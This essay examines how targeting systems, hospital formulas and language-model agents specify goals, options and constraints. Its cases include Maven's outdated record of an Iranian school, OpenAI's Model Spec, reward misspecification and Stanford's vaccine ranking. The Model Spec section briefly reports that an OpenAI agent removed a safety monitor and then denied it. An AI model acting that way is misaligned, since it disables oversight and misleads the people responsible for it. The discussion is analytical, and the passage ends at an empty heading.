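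Within two weeks, a US official and another person familiar with the targeting told The Washington Post (2026) that the US military appeared, from an initial inquiry, to have carried out the strike, probably because of an intelligence error. The New York Times (2026) reported that the site had once belonged to a neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Walls and separate entrances had apparently cut the school off from the base by 2017, and a satellite image from 2018 shows bright paint and a football pitch. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* found that the school was easy to identify online. US databases still listed the whole compound as military.

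An analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that was not linked to the official target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times report, adds that at least two intelligence databases had never been linked to it either. The main database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its replacement is years late, and in 2020 US government auditors pointed out long-standing problems.

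In planning terms, the represented state was wrong. The site was entered in Maven as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day, according to the officials who spoke to Bloomberg. Military experts told Albergotti that the US would have removed the site from its list if anyone had identified it as a school. The constraint that should have protected the children existed, but the people applying it had only an outdated label for the site. A heavier penalty for civilian deaths would probably not have saved the children, because an estimate of civilian harm depends on the same record. Somebody had recorded that the site was a school, but in a system that the planners did not use. The AI Clinician, by contrast, lacked facts that nobody had entered in the hospital's records.

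People disagree about how much the software contributed. In March, Albergotti's sources blamed the people who gather intelligence and build target lists, not AI. In September, officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had relied too much on Maven. Some users had expected it to flag outdated records or contradictions, although it is unclear why. Both accounts could be true, since people can create an error and then miss it because they trust a tool to catch it.

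Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts said the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data. The Decoder notes that under American doctrine, commanders decide whether to strike a target. David Petraeus, a retired US general, believes a human made the final decision in this case. But that person may have seen the same outdated label.

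Several important facts remain unknown:

- In March, the broadcaster Polskie Radio noted that it was unclear whether the military had used Claude for this target. Bloomberg's later account concerns Maven and does not settle that question.
- People briefed on the inquiry told The New York Times that they did not yet know why the military had used old information or who had failed to verify it.
- Commanders can order an optional check of the intelligence behind a target, but The Decoder could not establish whether they had done so for the school.

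The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility. President Trump at first blamed Iran. In May, the head of Central Command told Congress that the inquiry was complex because the school stood on an active missile site, according to Iran International's *CENTCOM chief says Iran school was on active missile site* (2026). In September, the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. That standard of proof is lower than a criminal court's. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by late November.

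### Faster checks and faster mistakes

The disaster is also the best argument for more automation. Albergotti argues that AI probably would not have made this error, because it can take in far more information than human-led systems, and that even an internet search could have revealed the school. Some targeting experts want software to compare every site with public maps and pass anomalies to a person. After the strike, Palantir added functions that look for reasons to disqualify a target, and someone familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already caught some anomalies.

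Suppose such a check covers a list of 1,000 sites, 10 of which have become civilian since anyone last looked at them. If the software catches nine of the 10 and wrongly flags 5% of the other sites, it would produce about 59 warnings, nine of them correct. If each warning takes a person an hour to investigate, 59 hours of work could remove nine civilian sites from the list, but one would remain. With 13,000 targets and the same rates, the check would miss 13 civilian sites. Even a much better check could therefore miss more civilian sites if the number of strikes grows faster than the check improves.

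The calculation also assumes that someone has those 59 hours. The US military's teams for reducing civilian harm had shrunk by about 90% in recent years, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. None of them reviewed the Minab site before the strike. One person would need about 167 hours to look at 1,000 targets for ten minutes each.

Faster planning could give people more time for these checks, but commanders can also use it to strike more targets. Bloomberg's sources said the pace of the first day left less time for confirmation. Noah Sylvia, a specialist at the defence think tank RUSI, said in The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) that commanders were under greater pressure to create targets quickly. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) argues that human analysts must know when to question a recommendation.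 This is hard for people who have little time and tend to defer to computed advice.

Constraining the software might work better than relying on people to be vigilant. For example, the software could exclude any site whose use nobody had confirmed within the past year. This rule would have removed the school from the list, whatever its label, unless someone had confirmed the old label without checking it properly. The rule would also shorten the list, so a headquarters that measured success by the number of targets would have a reason to relax it.

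Outsiders have little power to demand such a rule. The EU AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, and the families in Minab could not have known that an American database still listed the school as part of a base. In March 2026, more than 120 House Democrats wrote to the defence secretary to ask what part Maven and other AI tools had played in identifying the site. By September, the Pentagon had not answered them publicly. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon planned to withhold its findings until after the midterm elections.

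## Language-model agents that draw up their own options

A language-model agent is a program that generates text and can use tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a booking site, to carry out a task that a user describes in ordinary words. It may start with only a sentence, whereas a military staff works from written target lists and orders. Nobody lists the agent's states or actions in advance, but people still make choices that limit what it can recommend, and the model makes others itself.

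The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave, includes a hypothetical example (OpenAI, 2025). A user planning a business trip to London from 15 to 18 March asks the model to book flights from San Francisco, a hotel near Canary Wharf and ground transport, all through a saved travel account. In the response that OpenAI recommends, the model first sets out its plan and asks whether it is right. The plan includes non-stop flights, a budget of $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours, none of which the user had mentioned.

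Suppose the non-stop flights cost $1,900, the hotel $1,700 and the transfers $200. The total of $3,800 fits the budget. Flights with one stop would cost $1,100 and cut the total to $3,000, but a model that searches only for non-stop flights will not find them. Because the model stated its assumption, the user can correct it before paying. If the model had booked the trip without stating it, the user would have received a reasonable itinerary and no sign that a cheaper one existed.

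### Who fixes each part

The parts of a specification are the same as before, but they are spread over several places.

| Part | Where it comes from in a language-model agent | Who mainly decides |
|---|---|---|
| States | Messages, remembered conversations, files and search results that the model can read | The deploying organisation and the user, through the access they give |
| Actions | The available tools, and the options the model thinks of | The organisation for tools, the model for options |
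| Predicted effects | What the model learned in training or looks up | The AI company and the model |
| Success criterion | The request, and the model's guess about its purpose | The user and the model |
| Constraints | Fixed rules, the organisation's instructions and the user's limits | The AI company, the organisation and the user |
| Horizon | A deadline in the request, or the model's guess | The user and the model |

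Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises how OpenAI sees the division of labour. OpenAI writes the Model Spec and trains its models to stay within certain boundaries. Developers, the organisations that build applications on the models, direct those applications within the boundaries, and users direct the work within the limits set by OpenAI and the developers.

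The state can shrink during a task without the user noticing. OpenAI explained in 2025 that when a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, the software keeps the newest and most relevant messages. The user may not know which messages remain. An hour into a conversation, the model might therefore suggest a 7 a.m. flight to someone who wrote at the start that they could not travel before 9 a.m.

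An organisation can deliberately narrow the options of a model it deploys. In another of OpenAI's examples, a shop called Acme instructs its assistant not to bring up other shops and to steer customers back to Acme's own products. When a customer asks for a competitor's product, the model should follow the shop's instruction. The customer may never see that instruction, so someone who asks for the best kettle may not know that the assistant is choosing only from Acme's catalogue.

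OpenAI defended this latitude by arguing that overly restrictive businesses would be less competitive in an open market. That argument is fair for a company selling kettles, because customers can look elsewhere, but it is much weaker for a public service. If the council from the homelessness example ran an assistant that could discuss only shelter beds and flats, a tenant behind on the rent could not switch to another council, and might not know that rent support was possible.

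### Five levels of authority

The Model Spec settles conflicts between instructions by giving each one a level of authority. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report that compares the October 2026 version with its predecessor, lists five:

- Root rules, which no instruction in a conversation can override.
- System rules, which OpenAI can vary by product or by the user's age.
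- Developer-level defaults, which the deploying organisation can change.
- User-level defaults, which a user can change by saying so.
- Guidelines, which give way when the context makes it clear that they should.

OpenAI wants as many instructions as possible to be guidelines, to give users freedom and avoid paternalism. In the 2025 text, for example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate was enough to lift the guideline against swearing.

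A root rule works like a constraint in an ordinary planner. Lower-level rules are closer to a starting specification that other people can edit. They matter most when nobody edits them, which is probably common, since few people who ask for a hotel booking think to say how much risk it may carry.

In the 2025 version, a model was supposed to default to inaction when two root principles conflicted. Doing nothing was therefore always one of its options, whereas a military staff usually discards that option.

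### When the instructions run out

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It was the eighth version since May 2024. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company says it did so because its models now take more consequential actions and have to use judgement in situations their instructions do not address.

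A model that follows only the literal words of an instruction fails in cases its users did not foresee, but one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the user's judgement with its own (OpenAI's updated Model Spec, quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). The model should instead consider how the user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think again. It can point out that the user may regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has made.

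日本時事新聞 describes a user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse and who now wants a lava cake. Placing the order straight away counts as a violation because it ignores the earlier request, and so does flatly refusing, because it gives that request too much weight. The model should ask whether the user is making a deliberate exception or would like to wait a little before deciding.

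Before a conventional planning system ran, somebody would have had to choose how to weigh the user's earlier wish against the present one. Here the model can ask the user. That is an advantage over Boston's timetable software, which could not ask parents anything, but it depends on the model recognizing that it should ask and on the user being the one who bears the consequences.

An agent that asked about everything would be useless, so the model often has to guess what the user wants. Under the 2025 version, it was generally supposed to assume that users have goals and preferences like those of "an average, reasonable human being". Unless the evidence pointed the other way, it was also supposed to assume a weak preference for kindness, truth, self-actualisation and the flourishing of humanity. When the user's goals were unclear and the model could take actions, it was supposed to minimise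 the expected harm from irreversible mistakes. Together, these rules amount to a default success criterion that penalises irreversible mistakes.

The 2026 version adds a requirement to keep what the user said separate from what the model has inferred, which makes a guess easier to correct later. For example, if the model guesses from one booking that the user prefers non-stop flights and stores this as a fact, it may apply the preference to every trip for years. Storing it as a guess from one booking signals that the model should check it.

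### How harm to other people enters

OpenAI's main rule about unintended consequences covers what it calls side effects, such as spending money, deleting files or sending emails. In one of its 2025 examples, a user asks the model to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails. OpenAI recommends that the model show the user the list of newsletters first and archive the emails instead of deleting them. The model thus adds an option the user didn't mention, archiving, because it is easy to reverse.

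In the October 2026 revision, OpenAI moved this rule from the root level to the user level. According to 日本時事新聞, a model now needs "explicit and specific permission" for a side effect that would burden the user well beyond what the request implies, or that would harm other people beyond what social norms accept. It should also show the user the tradeoffs between cost, speed and quality when necessary.

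Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who compared the two versions line by line, regretted that the rule lost its place. He also reports an assessment by Anthropic's model Opus that the change makes no practical difference given what users could already do. Either way, the permission comes from the user. Suppose a housing officer asks an agent to fill 60 flats as fast as possible and authorises placements outside the borough. The officer has given explicit permission, but nobody has asked the 45 people who would have to move away from their relatives. The Spec's separate rules on serious harm still apply, and the new value of care extends to people affected by the model's work, but neither gives those 45 people a say in the officer's instructions.

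A new root-level section limits how far the model may act on its own view of the goal. The model should treat its judgement as fallible even when confident, and cooperate when authorised people want to monitor, correct, pause or replace it. If it disagrees with a decision, it should raise this through a legitimate channel where one exists. It may therefore question a success criterion, but may not quietly pursue a different one.

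### Who set the values

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published seven months before the reorganisation, describes how the company writes the Model Spec. Anyone at OpenAI can comment or propose a change. Dozens of employees have contributed text, and a group that includes research, product, legal and communications staff approves the final version. Members of the public can send feedback, and OpenAI attributes many changes to that feedback, but they do not get a vote.

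OpenAI writes the values down instead of relying on a capable model to work out good behaviour from an instruction to be helpful and safe. Intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, where success is objective, but OpenAI argues that "intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make" in ethics. With only a general instruction, the model would make those tradeoffs itself and nobody could debate them. The same reasoning applies to the council's choice between 30 days and two years.

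OpenAI does not want its models to pursue the benefit of humanity as a goal of their own. It says that training them to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's idea of what is good for society would mean adjudicating morality at a very broad level. This is a sensible reason for restraint, but the remaining defaults are not neutral, because someone at the company still had to decide what an average, reasonable person wants. That description might not fit a user in Lagos or one in Oslo.

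OpenAI's stated goals for the Spec include protecting the company from legal and reputational harm, but the 2025 version barred models from pursuing revenue for it. In the Spec's example, a user with little money asks about upgrading from the free plan, and the model should point out that the free plan may be enough. Readers can check that rule against what ChatGPT recommends, whereas patients could not check the British liver score until somebody built them a calculator.

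Mowshowitz's main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so neither a model nor a reader can learn from them what to do in difficult cases. The lava cake example is arguably one of these, because asking a question takes very little effort and affects only the person who answers. An example in which the user wants speed, a colleague would bear the consequences and the deadline is in ten minutes would reveal more about OpenAI's priorities.

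Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its corresponding document a constitution. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's principles and rules of action, and thinks the October revision may have widened the difference. Both companies choose the values that fill gaps in a user's request, but Anthropic's approach relies more on judgement formed in training, and OpenAI's more on written defaults. Outsiders can more easily identify and dispute a written default, though good judgement could cope better with a case that no rule anticipates.

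### What models do with the rules

The Spec describes how OpenAI intends its models to behave, usually up to three months ahead of how they actually behave. OpenAI says the two may differ because training can lag behind a new version, can accidentally teach something that contradicts it, and cannot cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in an unfamiliar case. This last problem matters most when a model fills gaps in a request, because such requests are often unfamiliar.

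In OpenAI's tests of compliance with an earlier version of its Model Spec, the later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s. Older models scored lower, partly because OpenAI judged them by rules it had written after training them, though it believes most of the improvement is real. The test uses a small number of scenarios to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible, so it shows roughly which rules the models follow but is a poor measure of how often an agent would badly fill a gap in its instructions during a week of office work.

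OpenAI still says its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). A week before the new version came out, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. One incident does not show how often this happens, but it does mean that a deploying organisation cannot assume its agent will always follow the published rules.

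### When the model writes the planning problem

Some systems use the language model only to translate the user's request into a formal planning problem, which a conventional planner then solves. The advantage is that the planner returns only plans that achieve the written goal, but it cannot check whether that goal matches what the user asked for.

Suppose the person in the earlier example of the keys and the front door asks, "get me out of the house with my keys, and leave it locked". The model writes the goal as being outside with the keys and omits the lock. The planner returns "get keys, open door, leave". The file has no errors and the plan achieves the written goal, but it leaves the house unlocked.

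The Planetarium benchmark, built in 2024 to catch this kind of mistake, tests whether a model-written problem is equivalent to a correct one, as well as whether a planner can solve it. GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, usually wrote problems that a planner could solve, but only a minority of them described the requested task. Models have improved enormously since then, so the result is a poor guide to how often current ones make the mistake. There is still reason to check the meaning separately, because a planner can solve a problem that misstates the task.

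A model that writes a reward function can make a subtler error by turning a prohibition into a trade-off. Suppose a user wants a delivery robot that works quickly and does not bump into people, and the model awards 10 points for each parcel and deducts 2 for each bump. A shift with eight parcels and no bumps scores 80. A shift with nine parcels and four bumps scores 90 − 8 = 82, so a robot maximizing its score would prefer the second shift. The function includes both of the user's wishes, but it rewards the robot for accepting up to four bumps to deliver one more parcel. The user never chose that ratio and would have to do the arithmetic to discover it.

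The human experts who wrote rewards for the hungry creature on a grid made the same kind of mistake, so this is not a reason to go back to writing every reward by hand. But an engineer who picks the number 2 has at least seen it and could have noticed the mistake, while a user who typed a sentence may not know that the number exists.

One remedy is to have the model state the formal problem in plain words before anything runs, as in the London example. A reader would immediately object to "I will treat four bumps as acceptable if they allow one more delivery", but not to a summary that says only "fast and safe delivery".

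### Whether the options widen or narrow

The strongest argument for language models is that they can generate options nobody listed. In the council's example, a model asked "how can we reduce homelessness with this budget?" may well include preventing evictions in its answer, because people have written a great deal about it. Its output can also include a question about whether the council cares more about next month or two years from now.

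Several of OpenAI's rules encourage models to consult users about options. Under the 2026 text, the model should briefly show the important trade-offs when there are several reasonable ways to do a task and the user has some reason to compare them. Mowshowitz adds that the model should check with the user when it sees a new opportunity they might want. Under the 2025 version, the model was supposed to tell the user and ask for approval if a broader scope would substantially improve the result.

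Other rules discourage such questions. A model should not turn a request for help into an unwanted lecture, and the 2025 text told it to avoid trivial clarifying questions. Both rules are reasonable. But a model that has confidently guessed one answer may think it trivial to ask "do you mean people already on the street, or people about to lose their homes?", even though in the council's case the answer decides which programme ranks first.

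Shared defaults could also make the recommendations of different organisations more alike. Suppose 20 councils each ask for the best homelessness programme without giving a deadline. If their own analysts had chosen one, perhaps 12 would have counted people off the street at 30 days and funded shelter, while eight would have counted people housed at two years and funded flats. If all 20 use a model that assumes 30 days, all 20 fund shelter. Because each answer looks sensible on its own, the uniformity would be noticed only if someone compared them.

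This is an inference from how defaults work, and a compliance score cannot confirm or refute it. Testing it would require giving several models the same brief, in several wordings, and counting the different courses of action they suggest. Counting the items on each list would be misleading, because ten suggestions for running a night shelter amount to only one option for a council deciding what to fund.

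There is better evidence that asking questions helps. In the San Francisco timetable experiment with simulated parents and officials, the language model did far better through conversation than after a single exchange. The first request therefore left out much of what the model needed to know, and the model could learn some of it by making proposals and hearing objections. However, the researchers had already defined the problem that determined the possible timetables. The model got better at finding out what a person wanted from the available options, which is a different skill from noticing that an option is missing.

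An organisation can prevent a model that has this second skill from using it. If the council gives its agent only the homelessness team's files and tells it to rank the programmes in them, the agent should rank shelter and flats. It may add a sentence suggesting that the council also look at tenants who are behind on their rent, but the committee will see that suggestion only if the officer who copies the ranking into the report includes it.

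## A hospital's vaccine rota and the appearance of neutrality

A specification short enough to fit on one slide can produce a result its sponsors did not expect. In December 2020, Stanford Medicine, a university hospital group in California, had 5,000 doses of its first COVID-19 vaccine and used a points formula to decide which staff would get them. NHPR's *Stanford Apologizes After Vaccine Allocation Leaves Out Nearly All Medical Residents* (2020) reported that only seven of more than 1,300 residents (doctors in training) were on the list.

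Many residents treated COVID-19 patients in person. According to Route Fifty's *Only Seven of Stanford's First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents* (2020), the hospital had asked them that same week to volunteer for intensive care. Some senior doctors who worked from home did get a place.

### What the formula counted

People had written the rules without machine learning. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents* (2020) describes a slide on which each employee gets a score between 0 and 3.48, and those with the highest scores are first in line. GovTech's *Stanford Vaccine Algorithm Left Frontline Workers at Back of Line* and BigDATAwire's *Algorithm Gets the Blame for COVID-19 Vaccine Snafu* (2020) list the algorithm's inputs.

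| Input | Why it mattered for residents |
|---|---|
| Age, with points for people of 65 and over or 25 and under | Most residents are too old for one group and far too young for the other |
| How common COVID-19 was in the person's job and department | Residents move between units, so they had no department to enter |
| Share of tests that were positive in the person's job and department | Same gap |
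| The job's share of all COVID-19 tests at the hospital | Depends partly on how many people do the job |
| State public health guidelines | Effect unclear |

The fourth input is an odd measure of risk. If 3,000 nurses and 300 respiratory therapists each take one test a week, the nurses account for ten times as many tests, even if each therapist is more exposed to the virus.

According to *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm* (Ross and Brodwin, 2020), the formula also appears to have ignored whether people saw patients in person. A 68-year-old who normally worked on a hospital ward could score highly for age and job while seeing patients only by video.

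With invented points, these choices could combine to give the senior doctor 0.5 for age, 0.6 for department and 0.4 for job. The resident would get only 0.4, for job, because the department is blank.

| Employee | Original score | Resident's department filled in | Department filled in and home working recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse in intensive care, aged 40 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Senior doctor at home, aged 68 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
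| Resident in intensive care, aged 29 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Filling in the resident's missing department adds a full point to their score but does not change the order. Recording only that the senior doctor works from home does not change it either, because the senior doctor still scores 0.9 to the resident's 0.4. In this example the resident moves ahead only if somebody corrects both records, or fills in the department and drops the points for age. The press reports do not show how much each choice contributed at Stanford. Residents were told about the missing location, while the head of paediatrics, Mary Leonard, blamed the effect of age.

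Leonard also said that most residents and fellows (doctors training in a specialty) were among the first 10,000 people in the ranking, so more than 640 of them must have ranked between 5,001st and 10,000th. Someone who checked the ranking against a delivery of 10,000 doses would have seen most of them included. The leadership, in Leonard's words, "did not recognize" that almost none would be in the first 5,000.

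### Deaths or infections

Even with complete records, somebody would have had to decide what the vaccine was for. Ross and Brodwin point out that a hospital trying to prevent deaths among its staff would give more weight to age, while one trying to prevent infections would give more weight to exposure. Stanford's formula seems to have leaned towards preventing deaths.

Suppose the hospital can vaccinate either 1,000 older staff who work at home or 1,000 residents, and the vaccine works perfectly. Without it, 1% of the older group would catch the virus and 5% of those infected would die. Among the residents, 10% would catch it and 0.1% of those infected would die.

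| Group vaccinated | Infections prevented | Staff deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Older staff at home | 10 | 0.5 |
| Residents | 100 | 0.1 |

If success means fewer staff deaths, the older staff come first; if it means fewer infections, the residents do. But residents also see patients, and if one in every 100 infected residents passed the virus to a patient who then died, vaccinating the residents would prevent 1.1 deaths in total, more than twice as many as vaccinating the older group. The order therefore depends on whether the hospital counts deaths or infections and, if it counts deaths, on whether it includes those of patients.

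Niraj Sehgal, the chief medical officer, described the same trade-off after the protests. He told The Stanford Daily that weighting severe illness would put younger workers lower, while weighting direct care of COVID-19 patients would put a different group lower, "perhaps at the expense of other equity goals". His account is fair, but staff needed it before the hospital published the list, particularly since Stanford Health Care's *COVID-19 Vaccine Media Kit* promised an "initial focus" on people caring for patients in the settings where patients are sickest.

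GovTech reports that at UCSF, the University of California's hospital in San Francisco, a group of doctors, administrators and specialists in ethics and equity instead put everyone who worked in the highest-risk areas, including cleaners, into one priority group. A surgical fellow got one of the first appointments by lottery. Nurses and residents made up just over half of the first 896 people vaccinated. UCSF had considered that protecting these workers might also protect the vulnerable people they met.

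### Who approved it, and who took the blame

On Friday 18 December, the day of the first vaccinations, residents and fellows protested at the hospital. BigDATAwire quotes the director of the ambulatory care team telling them, "There's problems with our algorithm." One protester shouted back, "Algorithms suck!"

News reports from that month do not identify who approved the formula. Stanford had a vaccine planning committee. Stanford Health Care's *With guidance from faculty experts, Stanford Medicine prepares to deploy COVID-19 vaccine* reports that one member also advised the federal government on immunisation. Several committee members declined interviews for The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine passes over front-line residents, fellows in initial vaccine allocation* (2020), and a spokesperson would not confirm how the formula worked. A neurology resident told NPR that people had reviewed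 the results several times and that no department chair or chief resident had taken part in the decision.

The day before the protest, the chief residents wrote that leaders had known about the error since Tuesday and had released the list anyway. After the protest, the hospital's leaders apologised and accepted full responsibility. Sehgal later declined to say whether they had known about the error in advance. He said the lists had been "intended for review" but had been published and taken as final.

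Nigam Shah, a professor at Stanford, told Ross and Brodwin that well-meaning people who wanted data to guide them had made an honest mistake, and this does not look like a plan to deceive anyone. But "our algorithm" was still a poor explanation, because people had made the choices that the algorithm carried out.

### How a choice comes to look like a finding

A draft ranking looks the same as a final one because both are columns of names and scores. A reader can't tell from a score of 2.31 that somebody decided how much age should count, or that a blank was counted as zero. By the time the list reached a department, these decisions had already been made, and most of the people affected had never heard them discussed.

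The committee also circulated only one ranking. If it had circulated two, one based on preventing deaths and one on preventing infections, any department head would have seen that there was a choice to make. Instead, a reader could object to a particular name but could not tell how many names would change under another defensible rule. Each person involved could also truthfully point to someone or something else: the committee to the state's guidelines, the analysts to the committee, and the manager facing the crowd to the formula. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum's warning about "optimal" as a justification applies equally to this ranking, although nobody called it optimal.

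In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter offered an explanation of why officials like this arrangement. He argued that they turn to calculation when outsiders distrust them and can challenge their decisions. One of his main cases is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which developed strict rules for weighing the costs and benefits of dams and harbours in response to pressure from rival agencies and other opponents. Officials who cannot expect people to accept their judgement, as a secure elite can, are safer with a rule that appears to leave no room for favouritism.

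Vaccine managers were exposed to this kind of criticism because thousands of their colleagues each had a claim to go first. Porter's account also fits Kaiser Permanente, a large hospital system that never considered an algorithm. Its infectious disease chief told GovTech that the decision could not be delegated "to anyone but our experts", which suggests that Kaiser expected others to trust its expertise. But two cases are weak evidence, and nobody has shown that fear of criticism was Stanford's motive.

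*Two Faces of Power* (1962), by the political scientist Peter Bachrach and the economist Morton Baratz, argues that a group has power both when it wins an open dispute and when it keeps a dispute from being aired. Their example is a faculty member who privately resolves to attack a long-standing policy at the next meeting, but then sits through the meeting in silence. A record of the votes would show no conflict. They added that people can keep disputes from being aired without meaning to.

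That last point matters for planning systems because most of the missing options in these cases look accidental. The question of whether staff at home should wait could go unasked without anyone suppressing it, because the people most likely to ask it had no seat on the committee.

Later critics objected that a "non-decision" is almost impossible to observe, since anyone can claim that some issue was kept off the agenda. A written specification makes non-decisions somewhat easier to investigate, because an outsider who has the list of inputs or actions can compare it with the options that other hospitals, councils or staffs considered. The comparison will not show whether anyone left an option out on purpose.

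### Whether a score changes what people care about

Organisations often defend these systems by saying that a person still decides. A risk score is supposed to improve an official's estimate of risk and leave the official to weigh that risk against other aims. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, tested whether scores also change how officials weigh risk, which would weaken that defence.

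An online study recruited 2,140 American adults. About half decided whether to release or detain defendants before trial, and the others decided whether to approve government loans for home improvements. Some saw a computer's estimate of the risk, from 0 to 100% in steps of ten, with no advice about what to do. The instructions described competing aims, such as protecting a defendant's liberty or helping low-income households.

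People might refuse more loans after seeing the scores because the scores convinced them that the applicants are riskier, or because they may now mind the same risk more. Asking everyone for both an estimate and a decision would have made them all think about risk, which would have spoiled the test. So Green and Chen assigned a quarter of the participants to estimate risk and the rest to make decisions, and used the average estimate for each applicant as a stand-in for what the deciders believed. If people estimate a borrower's risk of default at 30% with or without the score, but those who see the score refuse the loan more often, the score has changed how much weight people give to risk.

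Seeing risk scores changed participants' decisions in both settings. Those who saw scores for loans became more cautious at every level of risk. In Green and Chen's simulations, this reduced aid by 8.3%, so a programme that would have made 600 equal loans would make about 550. In the bail setting, participants reacted more strongly to each increase in risk, which raised the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. The scores had made people's predictions more accurate, but these changes in their decisions counteracted that benefit.

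The bail effect is small, and the participants were not judges or loan officers. The method also assumes that the people deciding saw the same risks as the people estimating. Green and Chen cite a separate experiment in which 340 judges sentenced defendants in hypothetical cases. Seeing a risk assessment made the judges more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a richer one. That study could not separate the two explanations, but it suggests that professional experience does not prevent such effects.

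If the result holds in practice, whoever chooses which quantity to display also influences how much it matters, even when the official is free to ignore it. If a council officer sees a default risk beside every application but no figure for what a repaired roof is worth to the family, the default risk is the only number the officer has to answer for.

### Less anger at a machine

Stanford's managers may have hoped that "the algorithm" would calm people down, and there is good evidence that it sometimes does. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues told participants about a technology company that hired almost no women because of its initial screening. Half the participants read that a human resources specialist had given women lower ratings, and the other half read that a self-learning algorithm had.

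The first study's analysis included 230 people. On average, they rated the algorithm 51 out of 100 for objectivity and the specialist 25, although both had done the same thing. The difference is 1.04 standard deviations, which is large for this kind of experiment. Participants also rated the algorithm less prejudiced, at 54 compared with 72 for the specialist.

In the second study, outrage averaged 61 out of 100 for the algorithm and 73 for the person, a difference of 0.42 standard deviations among 770 people. The first 240 recruits had not produced a statistically significant gap, so the researchers registered a plan to recruit more. Extending the sample this way would be a reason for doubt if the result stood alone, but they found the same pattern in five further studies covering race, age and sex. The largest of these, with 1,503 people chosen to resemble the British population, had the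 smallest gap, at 0.26 standard deviations.

Across the whole project, participants were also less likely to hold a company responsible or find it legally liable when an algorithm had discriminated. A company's reputation improved less when an algorithm reduced inequality than when its employees did.

An average of 61 is still a lot of anger, though, and other research points the other way. Bigman and colleagues cite earlier findings that people consider hiring decisions unfair simply because an algorithm makes them. Green and Chen list several studies in which people ignored accurate algorithmic advice.

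The residents at Stanford knew the managers and knew who was working from home, and they blamed the people in charge within a day. The participants in the experiments were strangers reading about an invented company, so the results probably apply best to people at some distance from a decision, such as voters, customers or a court. A person who is harmed and can see who made the decision has less reason to blame a machine. Most people ranked by a tax authority or a liver formula cannot see who made the decision.

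### Caseworkers who ignored the score

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyses recordings of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers decide which reports of possible child maltreatment to investigate. The county had randomly assigned some teams to see a score from 1 to 20 predicting how likely the authorities were to remove the child from home within two years. A score of 20 meant a 35% chance of removal, and anything below 9 meant less than 5%.

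In recordings covering 207 reports, the researchers found only two in which a high score changed the team's decision, both times towards looking into the case further. There was no statistically significant link between scores and decisions. Teams welcomed a score that matched their own view and gave little weight to one in the middle of the range. "That's a very neutral number for me," one caseworker said of a 12. When teams disagreed with a score, they usually explained why it must be wrong.

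Some of the caseworkers' explanations were good. The model used 460 facts from past records but nothing from the new report, so it could not account for the injury or divorce that had prompted the call. The caseworkers had been told this in training. One reasoned that a child hurt in a fight with a parent would have scored 1 if the family had had no history. Others misunderstood the model, for example by assuming that it counted parents' criminal records.

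This is evidence against the idea that officials simply follow a score, but it comes from one county, the caseworkers knew that researchers were recording them, and only some of the 207 reports came with a score. The researchers also found no hostility to the tool itself. Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman published a larger trial from the same county in 2025. Teams with scores investigated slightly more high-risk cases but did not dismiss more low-risk ones, which resembles the caution in Green and Chen's loan experiment.

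Procedure probably explains much of the difference between Douglas County and Stanford. The caseworkers discussed each report for several minutes and reached a view before they looked at the score. They also knew they had information that the model lacked. Stanford's departments received a finished list of names in order and had made no earlier judgement to compare it with. The physicians in the sepsis experiment fell somewhere in between, because the recommendation swayed some of them but most still chose something else.

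An organisation that wants people to question a system could easily copy the Colorado sequence by having staff write down their own answer before seeing the system's. This protects better against a bad recommendation than against a missing option, because staff won't write down an option they have never thought of.

### The case for writing the criterion down

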